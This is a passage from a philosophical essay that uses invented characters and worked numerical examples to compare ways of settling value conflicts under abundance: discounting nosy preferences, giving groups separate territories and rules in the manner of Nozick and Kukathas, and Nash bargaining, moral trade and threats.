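Cy may still lose that argument and will not regard the procedure as neutral. As Cy sees it, the planner asked two people what they cared about, then counted Ada's 4 and discarded Cy's 6. A defender can reply that the same rule protects Cy, because if Ada minds Cy's prayers, the planner discards her objection too. That protection has some value to Cy, but perhaps less than a world in which everyone keeps the human form.

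Counting every preference is not neutral either, because it makes Ada's freedom depend on how many people dislike what she does. It seems more honest to defend the filter as a liberal commitment than to call it impartial between liberals and everyone else. Chang roughly does this, basing the filter on equal concern and respect and on each person's authority over their own good.

### Full exclusion, a cap or a protected area

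A planner who finds full exclusion too drastic could give nosy preferences less weight. Counting them at half makes Ada's total 4 − 3 = 1, so she may have the change. With two people like Cy, however, the total is −2 again. Chang makes the same point about hatred of minorities: if the planner only discounts it, some ratio of persecutors to victims will still justify persecution. Many weak preferences can also outweigh a few strong ones, as with the billions who barely mind Ada's change. This weakens the philosopher R. M. Hare's earlier defense of counting every preference. He argued that no real hatred is intense enough to outweigh its victims' suffering, so such cases are too fantastic to test a moral theory.

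A cap on the combined weight of all such preferences avoids this problem. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels relays a comment by Russell that points towards a similar limit. If a right to life outweighs a deeply held belief, the belief's weight must have a limit.

Another option is to exclude external preferences only when they concern a protected personal matter, such as someone's body, worship or choice of partner. To compare the options, suppose that staging dog fights is worth 4 to Bo, and that ten people who will never see the fights each object with a strength of 6, for the dogs' sake. The sum does not include the dogs themselves.

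| Rule for preferences about others | Ada's change, one objector | Ada's change, ten objectors | Bo's dog fights, ten objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full | −2, banned | −56, banned | −56, banned |
| Count at half weight | 1, allowed | −26, banned | −26, banned |
| Cap the combined weight at 3 | 1, allowed | 1, allowed | 1, allowed |
| Exclude all | 4, allowed | 4, allowed | 4, allowed |
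| Exclude only on protected matters | 4, allowed | 4, allowed | −56, banned |

Only the last rule lets Ada change her body however many people object and also stops the dog fights. The cap also protects people least in small matters, where interference is hardest to justify. If Ada wanted only a new hair colour, worth 2 to her, a cap of 3 would let the objectors stop her.

American law already contains something like the last rule. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the Supreme Court held that a state could not take a child from a divorced mother because she had married a man of another race. The court accepted that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but held that the law "cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". Judges could keep prejudice out of one kind of decision without having to measure the neighbours' feelings or decide what to do about prejudice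 in general.

The rule depends on a list of protected matters, and preferences alone can't supply the list. Sen faced the same difficulty when he limited the Pareto principle to make room for private choices. Cy will say that the human form belongs to everyone and should not be on the list. The best answer is probably that each person has a stake in their own body that no one else can have, but Cy can understand that answer and still reject it. This rule seems the best of those in the table, because it still counts concern for animals and strangers and gives no advantage to large majorities. It moves the dispute to a question that people can argue about openly, but doesn't end it.

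Like any discount on nosy preferences, the rule requires knowing people's reasons, which a vote against Ada's clinic doesn't reveal. Dworkin defended rights partly because a democracy that cannot separate the two kinds of preference can at least prevent the majority from making some decisions.

### Signs of a badly drawn filter

A planner should be suspicious if merely rewording a preference changes the result. Cy might stop asking that Ada keep her human form and ask instead for peace of mind, which Cy cannot have if Ada changes. The request now sounds personal, so the 6 goes back into the sum. Chang observes that Dworkin never defined a "good", and that if getting one's way about other people counts as a good, every external preference is also personal.

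Offering a substitute, as in the test for means and ends, shows whether the new description is true. Someone who just doesn't want to see altered bodies would be content with a separate beach, and that preference should count. Cy would refuse both the beach and a drug that removed all distress about the matter, because Cy wants the change not to happen even if Cy never hears of it. But a planner who tries to prevent redescription by counting only people's own physical and sensory experiences would exclude too much. Cy's wish to leave the graves undisturbed would count for nothing whenever Cy was away from the island.

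Envy can still affect the result in a similar way after a planner tries to exclude it. Suppose the planner deletes every term containing Ada's wellbeing from the formula for Bo's utility. That leaves (1 + *e*)*b*, so if *e* is 0.2, Bo's wellbeing counts 1.2 times and Bo is rewarded for being envious. Removing the whole comparison leaves *b*, which gives Bo's wellbeing the same weight as anyone else's.

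Another warning sign is a filter that excludes preferences on only one side. Suppose two of Ada's friends each put a value of 3 on her getting the change she wants. A planner who adds their combined 6 to her 4 but leaves out Cy's 6 is counting the outsiders who approve and ignoring the one who objects. Harsanyi had a reason for treating goodwill and malice differently, but it doesn't apply here because Cy's objection isn't malicious.

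A filter also excludes too much if it gives the planner a reason to override sacrifices people choose to make. Dworkin would exclude even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that the planner would then give no weight to the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who would not perform for the fee alone but does so because they enjoy pleasing an audience. A planner who ignores that enjoyment would see the performance as a mistake and have a reason to stop a concert that both the singer and the audience want.

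## Giving groups separate territories and rules

Even with the best filter, Ada and Cy live under the same laws and argue about which matters those laws should protect. They could instead live apart, with each group making the rules for its own territory and everyone free to move. The usual obstacle is a lack of room. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who shows dissatisfied groups the way to empty islands, but he concedes that the real world lacks such a "vast frontier of unsettled land". Under abundance, people could build new islands or settle other planets, so no group would have to take land from another.

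### Nozick's framework and Kukathas's archipelago

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick names more than thirty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Picasso, and finds it incredible that one kind of society could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities of any kind, but may not force anyone into one. Communities that people dislike lose members, and other communities copy the successful ones. Nozick argues that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, people would be more likely to discover it this way than by designing it in advance.

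The communities need not be liberal. Nozick would let them restrict books or sexual behaviour, and a small communist community could forbid members to opt out of equal sharing. Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of the Amish, who choose to live without electricity. Outsiders have no grounds for stopping them as long as the community holds nobody captive.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas pictures a liberal society as a sea and associations as its islands. According to *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021), the members of each association set its rules and may enforce them, and those who won't comply leave or face exclusion. This freedom has value even for people who care little about freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs, whether or not they chose them.

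Nozick puts a minimal state above the communities, whereas Kukathas prefers competing and overlapping authorities, none of which rules the others. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports Kukathas's objection that the state's taxes might crush communities that produce little surplus. Abundance would answer that objection, but a state strong enough to protect the communities could still dominate them, a problem Nozick acknowledges and leaves to others.

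### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought applies the idea to space. Suppose most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group wants the greatest total wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia, while the minority did the same with all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

*Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar division. The space near Earth goes to everyday values, such as raising children and seeing friends, and the distant galaxies go to values that can always be furthered with more resources. The essay illustrates the gain with two groups that prefer different regions, each valuing its preferred region at 100 and the other at 1.

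| Division | Value to the everyday group | Value to the expansive group |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both regions | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Everyday group gets near space, expansive group gets the galaxies | 100 | 100 |
| The reverse | 1 | 1 |

The groups gain from the swap because they want different places. If both wanted as many galaxies as possible, they would gain nothing from it. The calculation also holds only if neither group minds what the other does. If the other group's use of the galaxies were worth −150 to the everyday group, the division would be worth 100 − 150 = −50 to it, and it would rather the galaxies stayed empty.

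The essay puts the chance of such a future at about 5%, the product of four rough guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of value have comparable influence, 45% that they still want different resources when the division happens, and 30% that the division lasts. The low result is a useful warning against counting on such a future, although little evidence supports the individual numbers.

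### What separation does to each kind of conflict

Separate territories work well for **nosy preferences** that concern only the neighbourhood. Suppose 60 of a village's 100 residents want no music on the day of rest and the other 40 want a festival. Any single rule disappoints at least 40 people, but two villages can satisfy all 100. If 15 of the 60 object to festivals on that day anywhere in the world, however, they remain dissatisfied no matter how far away the second village is.

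Cy is like those 15. Nozick distinguishes a small community, whose members can't avoid seeing what offends them, from a nation, where they may only know that it happens. He holds that this knowledge can make someone very unhappy without anyone having harmed them or violated their rights. Under this view, Cy could live among people who all keep the human form, but could not stop Ada from changing hers elsewhere. *Stratified Utopia* suggests blocking information about the stranger regions from reaching people near Earth. That might help someone upset by the news, but not Cy, whose objection doesn't depend on hearing about the change.

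**Rank** is easier to share among separate communities if people care only about their standing in their own, but Ada and Bo each want to be first among all composers. Separation could also start contests between communities. Forethought imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. *Stratified Utopia* replies that people show off with expensive things more than with large ones, and that rivals have reason to call off a contest that leaves their ranking unchanged. But prices would mean little under extreme abundance, and a rival who expects to win has less reason to call off the contest.

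Territorial division fails most plainly with **exclusive claims**, because somebody has to receive the disputed place. Bo and Cy could each have an island with its own laws and still both want the ancestral one. In the comments on *Stratified Utopia*, its author concedes that contested holy sites are an exception to the hope that nobody would have to mourn anything. In the author's example, some people long for a new Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount, but building it would mean demolishing Al-Aqsa, and other people would grieve for the mosque.

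Separating groups can even create competing claims to the same place. A commenter asks whether people who want to live forever or have mechanical bodies would have to leave Earth. The author thinks that might be a plausible bargain, but an unnecessary one if their neighbours didn't mind. If they did, both groups could want the original Earth, and the group that left would lose a home that no copy could replace.

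Separate territories can protect **sacred values** that concern only what happens within a group's own borders. If the burial ground lies in Cy's territory, Cy's community can forbid building there without discussing a price. But separate territories cannot satisfy someone with a sacred duty to prevent an act everywhere, such as a believer who must stop blasphemy in other groups' territories as well as their own.

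Some pairs of views leave little room for compromise. Another commenter on *Stratified Utopia* contrasts a person who sees wild nature as a pit of suffering with one who thinks life in an environment managed by AI would be torture. If each cares about every place, each would count the other's territory as a disaster. The author has no good answer for a value that demands an end to all suffering on Earth, but thinks such values are rare. That may be true of this demand, but it is much less convincing for objections that apply everywhere, since most opponents of slavery would also object to slavery in another galaxy.

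### Who guarantees the right to leave

A community's rules bind only willing members if anyone unwilling can leave. Nozick has a central authority enforce the right to leave, stop communities from invading each other, and judge disputes they can't settle peacefully. In the Slate Star Codex essay, a central government gives free transport out to anyone who asks at one of its embassies, and uses its army against any community that tries to stop them from leaving.

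Some departures are harder to judge. Nozick mentions a person whose community paid for their education on the understanding that they would use it there, a parent who would abandon a family, and an offender who wants to escape punishment. Alexander proposes extra taxes on people who accept an expensive education and then move somewhere with low taxes. Abundance would make the cost of education trivial, but it would not replace the parent or settle whether the offender deserved punishment.

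People may also want to bind themselves in advance. Nozick thinks a free system would let someone sell themselves into slavery. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that this conflicts with the framework's purpose of letting everyone belong to the community they like best. If a person's preferences change, the contract would keep them in a community they no longer like best. An unlimited right to leave seems safer, because contracts that nobody can escape would bring back the conflicts that separation was meant to end.

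Maximising the number of people who like where they live is not enough either. Bader describes a community that would collapse without one particular member, who would rather be elsewhere. If a congregation has only one priest, for example, forcing the priest to stay might satisfy hundreds of people and make only one unhappy. The right to leave therefore has to hold even when overriding it would satisfy more people.

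The right to leave is also of little use to someone whom no other community will admit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit and the right to exclude separately, and the two can conflict, because every community could turn the same person away. Alexander's solution is a capital city that must admit everyone. Abundance would let rejected people build their own town, but it could not supply them with companions.

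Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) shows how private choices alone can produce this result. White residents might agree to shun a family and any white person who refused to join in. Each would only be choosing whom to associate with, but together they could sustain a system like apartheid that some people had no real way to escape. More territory would help those people leave, unless the group had spread its influence to the places they could reach.

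Even when people are free to leave a community, leaving takes more than transport. Nozick says "don't join" is a stronger reply to a critic than "leave", because someone who has spent much of their life in a community has formed attachments there. He suggests that people who join could require compensation if the community later changes its character. Under abundance, money would be poor compensation for losing friends. Alexander notes that few Americans who threaten to move to Canada ever go, though it is close, rich and mostly shares their language.

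A stable population is therefore weak evidence that people are content. Bader argues that a community isn't its members' utopia if they stay only because moving is too hard, and that a state with more than minimal powers might be needed to make moving easier. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, agree with Kukathas that conscience should be protected but argue that freedom to leave doesn't protect it adequately. Their objection is strong for someone in a strict religious community who loses their faith and must then choose between living honestly and living with their family.

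### What children are owed

Children born inside a community never chose it. Nozick says that somebody must make sure they know about the alternatives, but he leaves open how to do this when their community objects. A strict community, for example, may think it important that its young people not learn about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

In Alexander's archipelago, a representative of the central government teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to leave for them. The government also enforces strict laws on child-rearing, because children may be too young to know that they can escape or may feel that leaving would betray their family.

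Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* favors letting children who received a poor education sue their parents or community leaders once they grow up. It argues that the state probably wouldn't need to step in often, since a community has to trade for medicine and other goods, which gives it a reason to teach useful skills and brings in news of the outside world. Extreme abundance weakens both parts of this case, because a community with every reproducible good could keep its children ignorant without becoming poor, and its leaders would have little fear of paying damages.

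A required class therefore looks more necessary in a rich world than in a poor one. Communities that want to raise children in a single faith could fairly object that the class interferes with them. But without it, a community could keep its members by making sure they never wanted anything else. Bader notes that if utopia only requires everyone to prefer their own community, even brainwashing could produce it.

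### What no community may do

The shortest list of universal rules would ban invasion, kidnapping and killing. Bader shows why the ban on killing needs its own justification. If the only aim were for every living person to like their community, a ruler could achieve it by killing everyone who didn't. The Slate Star Codex essay adds bans on pollution that harms other communities and on broadcasting to communities that don't want the broadcasts.

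Each addition makes the territories less separate. Alexander distinguishes a strict idea of harm, which covers little beyond violence and theft, from a loose one that includes damage to the moral fabric of society. Under the loose idea, Cy could claim that Ada's new body harms everyone, and they would again be fighting over a single law. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't particularly value but a minority values highly.

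A list that is too short also has victims. The right to leave doesn't help animals, which can't ask to go. Forethought also expects that people could design digital minds that never complain and enjoy their servitude, although creating them might still be wrong. Anyone who thinks these beings matter has a reason to want some rules about their treatment to apply everywhere. Such rules seem right in principle, since separation lets people live by their own values but gives them no obvious claim over beings that can't choose. But people would have to agree on which beings matter, and moving apart doesn't help them agree.

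### Communities that want to rule others

Nozick distinguishes three attitudes people may have toward their own idea of utopia. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it. Missionary utopians want everyone to join but would use only persuasion. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force people to join. The framework suits existential utopians completely, and missionaries can support it because they want converts to come freely. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. Nozick accepts that not everyone can be satisfied, especially when some people will be satisfied only if others are not.

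Bader points out that imperialist communities can exist under the framework, contrary to what some critics have thought. Imperialists may live together under the laws they favour and wish that everyone else had to obey them too. The central authority stops them only if they act on that wish. Likewise, Cy could belong to a community devoted to preserving the human form and could send speakers, but not soldiers, to every other island.

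This arrangement contains the conflict without ending it. Imperialists would keep looking for chances to change the framework, and they would have plenty of weapons. The other communities would need an effective defence, and probably a way to detect attacks before they began.

### Whether the framework is itself a liberal value

Cy may object that the framework only appears neutral. It lets Ada do what she wants and forbids Cy to stop her, which is the liberal position. Bader quotes a similar objection from Fowler, that the communities would see the minimal state as imposing its own values.

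Bader accepts that any overall arrangement imposes something on people who would prefer a different one. He argues that people's preferences about their own community can, in principle, all be satisfied together, while preferences about other people's communities cannot. If utopia has to be best for everyone who lives in it, only preferences about one's own community can define it. This explains why the framework leaves out Cy's main want, but it will persuade only people who already accept that definition of utopia. Someone who thinks certain things must never happen in a good world has no reason to start from what everyone can have at once.

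Nozick offers a different reason to accept the framework. Most utopians believe that good and rational people would freely choose their way of life, so they should expect to eventually win people over without force. This argument should appeal to a confident missionary, but it gives Cy little reason to accept the framework if Cy expects some people to go on choosing new bodies forever.

The better defence is that the framework requires less agreement than its rivals. People under a single set of laws have to settle how everyone will worship, marry, share property and treat their bodies, while people under the framework have to agree only on a short list of prohibitions, the right to leave and some protection for children. Not everyone will accept even this, and Cy has to give up a great deal while Ada gives up nothing she wants. Cy might still prefer the framework to a single set of laws,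 because under those laws a majority that came to admire new bodies could require Cy's grandchildren to have them.

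## Bargaining when payments no longer help

Under Nozick's framework, Cy gives up a great deal and gets nothing from Ada in return. In ordinary politics, people in Cy's position often ask for compensation, and the two sides look for terms they both prefer to continuing the quarrel. Bargaining theory is a way to work out which terms are available and select one.

### The product of gains

A bargaining problem consists of the results that two parties could reach by agreement and a disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two fully rational people would agree on if they knew each other's tastes and bargained equally well. Nash counted lotteries among agreements as agreements too, and set these conditions:

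- No other available agreement is better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are exactly alike, they gain equally.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.
- The scale used to measure either party's utility makes no difference.

Only the Nash solution meets all four conditions. It is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

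The proof measures each party's utility so that both gain exactly 1 from the agreement with the largest product of gains. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that gave such an agreement a small chance, and the original agreement otherwise, would have a product above the maximum of 1. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger set of options that treats the parties alike and also has no gains adding up to more than 2. In that larger set, the first two conditions require a gain of 1 each. Removing the extra options doesn't change the outcome, so the parties still gain 1 each.

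In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to him and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a larger product. Under abundance they would have no reason to swap, because each could have his own set of all nine objects.

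Nash's example also assumes that neither party can affect the other's wellbeing without the other's consent. But Ada's change would make Cy worse off whether or not Cy agreed to it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) extends the theory to two-person cases in general, but the disagreement point then depends on what each party may do alone.

### Payments that add too little

When one party dislikes what the other wants, they usually reach a deal through side payments. Abundance can make these payments useless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose material goods can give a person at most 10 units of utility. Cy would need 6 more units to accept the change to Ada's body, and Ada would need 4 more to give up the change.

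| Recipient's material utility | Most that a payment can add | Enough for Cy, who needs 6? | Enough for Ada, who needs 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | No | No |

At a wealth level of 2, a deal is possible if somebody has the goods to pay with. As wealth grows, Cy, who minds more, becomes impossible to compensate above a level of 4, and Ada above 6. At 9, no fortune is large enough to compensate either of them. Poor people often cannot afford to compensate each other, while under abundance anyone could afford to pay but the recipient would have almost nothing left to buy.

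The result depends on the cap on Cy's utility. If Cy's utility were the natural logarithm of wealth, there would be no cap, but gaining 6 more units of utility would always require multiplying Cy's wealth by about 403. Someone with a linear want, such as a collector who values each new galaxy as much as the last, would still accept payment in galaxies. The illustration also leaves out the anger that offers of money can cause when a value is sacred. That anger would make a deal harder at every level.

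### Bargaining over a probability

If Ada and Cy cannot pay each other, they could still bargain over the probability *p* that Ada is allowed to have the change. Compared with each person's worst result, a given *p* is worth 4*p* to Ada and 6(1 − *p*) to Cy.

Suppose that without an agreement, Ada and Cy face an endless lawsuit, which keeps Ada from changing her body but leaves Cy as unhappy as if she had. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and the product of gains, 4*p* × 6(1 − *p*), is largest when *p* is 1/2. Now suppose Ada could get a partial change during the lawsuit, worth 2 to her, which Cy would mind as much as the full one. The product becomes (4*p* − 2) × 6(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 3/4.

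| If they do not agree | Disagreement point (Ada, Cy) | Nash solution for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit leaves both at their worst | (0, 0) | 1/2 |
| Ada gets a partial change | (2, 0) | 3/4 |
| Ada may go ahead | (4, 0) | 1 |
| A ban stays in force | (0, 6) | 0 |

In each row, *p* is halfway between the lowest probability Ada would accept and the highest Cy would accept. If Ada may go ahead without an agreement, she will accept no probability below 1. The result therefore depends mostly on what happens if they don't agree, and in the last two rows it depends only on that.

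In the first row, the strength of Cy's objection doesn't affect the result. If the change lowered Cy's utility by 600 instead of 6, *p* would still be 1/2, because the scale of each person's utility doesn't count. This avoids comparing utility between people, which Arrow thought meaningless, and it prevents Cy from gaining by exaggerating every complaint a hundredfold. But someone who cares desperately also gets no more than someone who barely cares, which many people will find unfair.

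Some economists reject Nash's condition about removed options. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a solution that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. The two solutions agree in all four rows of the table. They differ if, for example, a court rules that Ada may have at most an even chance and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash solution is still 1/2, because the court removed only options that the parties would not have chosen. But the most Ada could gain has fallen from 4 to 2, while Cy could still gain 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is now 1/3, which gives each of them two-thirds of their largest possible gain. The choice of solution changes *p* by only 1/6 in this example, while the disagreement point can move it from 0 to 1.

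The number of people bargaining can matter just as much. Suppose ten people like Cy take part, and a lawsuit would leave everyone at their worst. The product becomes 4*p* multiplied by ten factors of 6(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 1/11. With eight billion objectors, Ada would have almost no chance, as would also happen if a planner added up how much everyone minds. If the default is that she may go ahead, *p* stays at 1 however many people object.

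### Choosing the default

The obvious default is what would actually happen without an agreement. Nobody then has a reason to walk away from the deal, but strong parties do better simply because they are strong. Le Pargneux and Cushman explain in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* that a party's power depends on its stakes in the agreement and its alternatives if talks fail. They find that people's moral judgements reflect differences in bargaining power to some extent. That may make an unequal deal easier to accept, but it doesn't show that the deal is fair.

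Using the status quo has a similar effect. Someone content with it has little to gain from any agreement, so they can hold out for better terms. Cy is in this position if new bodies are illegal today, and Ada is if they are legal.

When a planner applies the theory on paper, nobody is actually bargaining, so there may be no fact about what would happen without an agreement. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) addresses this problem in a different setting, treating the moral theories that one undecided person finds plausible as parties bargaining over what the person should do. One default it considers gives each party its worst result among the available options. Another picks a party at random and lets it decide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with two options, the Nash solution from the worst-result default is the same as picking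 a party at random, which is why *p* was 1/2 in the first row.

The worst-result default can penalise people who have more to fear, even though it looks neutral. Suppose that, compared with the present, one plan gives Ada 1 and Cy 5, while another gives Ada 2 and Cy 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the second plan wins. But suppose the worst possible result is 1,000 below the present for Ada and only 1 below it for Cy. Measured from there, the products are 1,001 × 6 = 6,006 and 1,002 × 4 = 4,008, so the first plan wins. Ada now gets 1 instead of 2 because her worst possible result is so bad, even though neither plan leads to it.

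Choosing at random who decides treats people equally, but it gives Cy an even chance of controlling Ada's body. Equal chances seem right for the island, where neither Bo nor Cy has a better claim, but wrong for Ada's body, which is already hers. It is probably better to settle people's rights first and use those as the default, so that Ada may go ahead unless she agrees not to. Cy could still bargain, but would have to offer her something.

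This makes the theory much less useful for settling the original dispute, because the hard part is deciding what rights people have. Cy will say that the default should be a ban, and a formula based on gains over the default can't determine what the default should be. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth 1977) shows how central the default is. Nash required that no available agreement be better for both parties than the one chosen. Replacing that condition with the requirement that both parties gain over the default gives the same solution.

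### Trading one concession for another

If Cy has to offer Ada something that abundance does not supply, Cy could offer to act differently. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the same cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they consider a larger improvement in the world.

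Moral trade can also work between people who are directly opposed. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they both give the money to Oxfam instead. Even if Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each.

Abundance would undo much of this. Victoria could not offer to relieve poverty if nobody was poor, and Oxfam would not need the $2,000. Rebecca and Christopher could still agree to stop campaigning and spend the time on something they both value. They could also trade votes, which would stay scarce because an unlimited supply would make them worthless. In the American presidential election of 2000, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe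 ones. Each voted for the other's candidate, so Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader still got one towards the 5% he needed for federal funding.

A similar exchange could settle the dispute over Ada's body if Cy did something that Ada minded. Suppose Cy's family hunts dolphins every summer. The hunt is worth 2 to Cy, but Ada thinks it is cruel, and it is worth −7 to her. If both do as they like, Ada gets 4 from changing her body and −7 from the hunt, for a total of −3. Cy gets 2 from the hunt and −6 from Ada's change, for a total of −4. If Ada keeps her human form and Cy stops hunting, both get 0. They don't need money to make this trade, and neither has to change their mind about bodies or dolphins.

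As in the example of Cy's prayers, both gain from stopping because each minds the other's conduct more than they value their own. Defaults matter here too, because Cy would have nothing to offer if the law already banned the hunt to protect the dolphins.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) makes the general case for such deals. Two groups with different values may disagree on one issue but share an aim that one of them cares about more. That group can give some ground on the disputed issue in return for more help with the shared aim. The essay argues that groups competing for power, such as deep ecologists and people who care most about animal welfare, may both expect to do better this way than by fighting for complete control.

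### Keeping to the trade

Ada and Cy each have to know that the other is keeping the agreement. Ord suggests that parties could deposit money that they lose if they cheat, but under abundance nobody would miss the money. Renewing the agreement every year would work better. If Cy hunted again, Ada could go ahead with the change, and if she went ahead first, Cy could resume hunting. Yearly renewal protects Cy less if the change is permanent, because Ada would then have what she wanted for good. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts that neither side can break, which would remove much of this problem.

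It is harder to know what the other person would have done without the trade. Cy gets nothing from Ada's promise if she had already decided to keep her human form. Cy might also take up hunting just to have something to give up. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord thinks people would stop making such offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good, but that would help only if they noticed the harm in time.

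Trades are also harder to arrange among many people. If a million people share Cy's objection, they all benefit when Ada keeps her human form, but each would rather someone else made the concession. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* argues that large gains from trade therefore require coordination, and that governments have usually solved the problem by making everyone contribute. A tax would do little under abundance. A government could instead make everyone give up hunting, but the trade would then be involuntary for those who prefer to hunt.

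An agreement can also harm people who had no part in it. Cy's cousins may mourn the hunt, and others who want new bodies may lose an ally. Ord thinks the effects on outsiders would usually be good, since many of them share the views of one party or the other, but nothing guarantees this.

### What an exchange can settle

Exchange works best for nosy preferences when each side minds something the other does. In the original case, Ada doesn't mind how Cy lives, so Cy can't offer to give up anything she objects to, and this makes a tolerant person harder to bargain with than a nosy one.

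Exclusive claims are also good candidates for trading if the parties disagree about which unique things matter most. Suppose Bo and Cy both claim a family shrine on the mainland as well as the island. Each values the island at 6, but Bo values the shrine at 2 and Cy values it at 7. Tossing a coin for each place would be worth 4 to Bo and 6.5 to Cy on average. If Bo takes the island and Cy takes the shrine, they get 6 and 7 for certain, so both do better, though Cy still wants the island. If only one place were in dispute, they would have to share it or hold a lottery.

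Trading would help much less in Ada and Bo's contest, because audiences decide whom to admire. Bo could promise to stop composing in return for a favour, but Ada might take little pride in beating a rival who had stood aside. Bo would also have to want the favour more than first place.

Nash's theory does not cover strictly sacred values. Nash assumes that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. This fails for someone who refuses even the smallest risk to the graves. If A is undisturbed graves with a fortune, B is undisturbed graves with a modest income, and C is disturbed graves, that person considers any lottery with a chance of C worse than B. They might still trade one sacred value for another, but could not bargain over the probability that someone will dig up the graves.

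A new option can sometimes do better than an exchange. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one option is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each. A coin toss between the first two options gives each party 0.5 on average. Multiplying the two parties' values gives 0.25 for the coin toss and 0.49 for the compromise. Ada and Cy might find a similar compromise if Ada would be nearly as happy with an extraordinary body that Cy still recognised as human.

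Forethought uses the term "hybrid good" for an outcome that serves two views at once, such as a society with both bliss and wisdom. The worshippers of rival gods in its example have little to exchange. They also have no hybrid good, because no single act of worship can honour both gods in the way each side requires. They would not need to trade if each wanted only to worship in their own way, but they come into conflict when each wants the same temple, the same village or as much worship of their own god as possible.

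### Early bargains and late ones

The result also depends on when people bargain. As people grow richer, they turn to the wants that take longest to satisfy. Forethought points out that an early Nash bargain could therefore give many of them most of what they want with relatively few resources, by providing comforts. In a later bargain, any further gain would have to come from the goods they can never get enough of.

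In the earlier illustration, waiting also makes it impossible to compensate Cy. An agreement signed when Cy's material utility was 2 could add the 6 units Cy needed. But if everyone later became rich, Cy would have had those goods anyway and might feel cheated. A lasting agreement would therefore need strong enforcement, and it seems unfair to hold Cy's descendants to terms whose benefits have disappeared.

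Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain control of nearly all future resources. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. If every doubling of resources is worth the same to them, this gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share would give each country 5,000, but once one has pulled ahead, it has no selfish reason to sign.

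People also don't yet know what they would want after much more reflection. Forethought suggests that this could make them more willing to accept a shared procedure for reflecting now than after they know its outcome. Cy, for example, might agree to milder rules about new bodies while it is still possible that Cy's grandchildren will want a new body.

People may sign away things whose value they do not yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and many people sold them almost at once for very little. Forethought proposes limiting how much anyone can commit and allowing people to cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start. Under abundance, someone who sold a voucher too cheaply could still have any amount of goods later, so these safeguards seem especially important for things that abundance can't replace, such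 as a family's ancestral island.

### Threats

A party can also improve its position by making disagreement worse for the other side. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Voluntary trade, by contrast, leaves both parties better off by their own standards.

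The effect on the Nash solution can be large. Suppose new bodies are banned unless Cy agrees, so the disagreement point is (0, 6) and *p* is 0. Ada has no wish to dig up the burial ground, but she credibly threatens to do so if they fail to agree. If this would lower Cy's payoff by 6 and leave Ada's unchanged, the disagreement point moves to (0, 0) and *p* rises to 1/2. If it would lower Cy's payoff by 12, the disagreement point is (0, −6) and *p* is 1, so Ada gets everything she wants.

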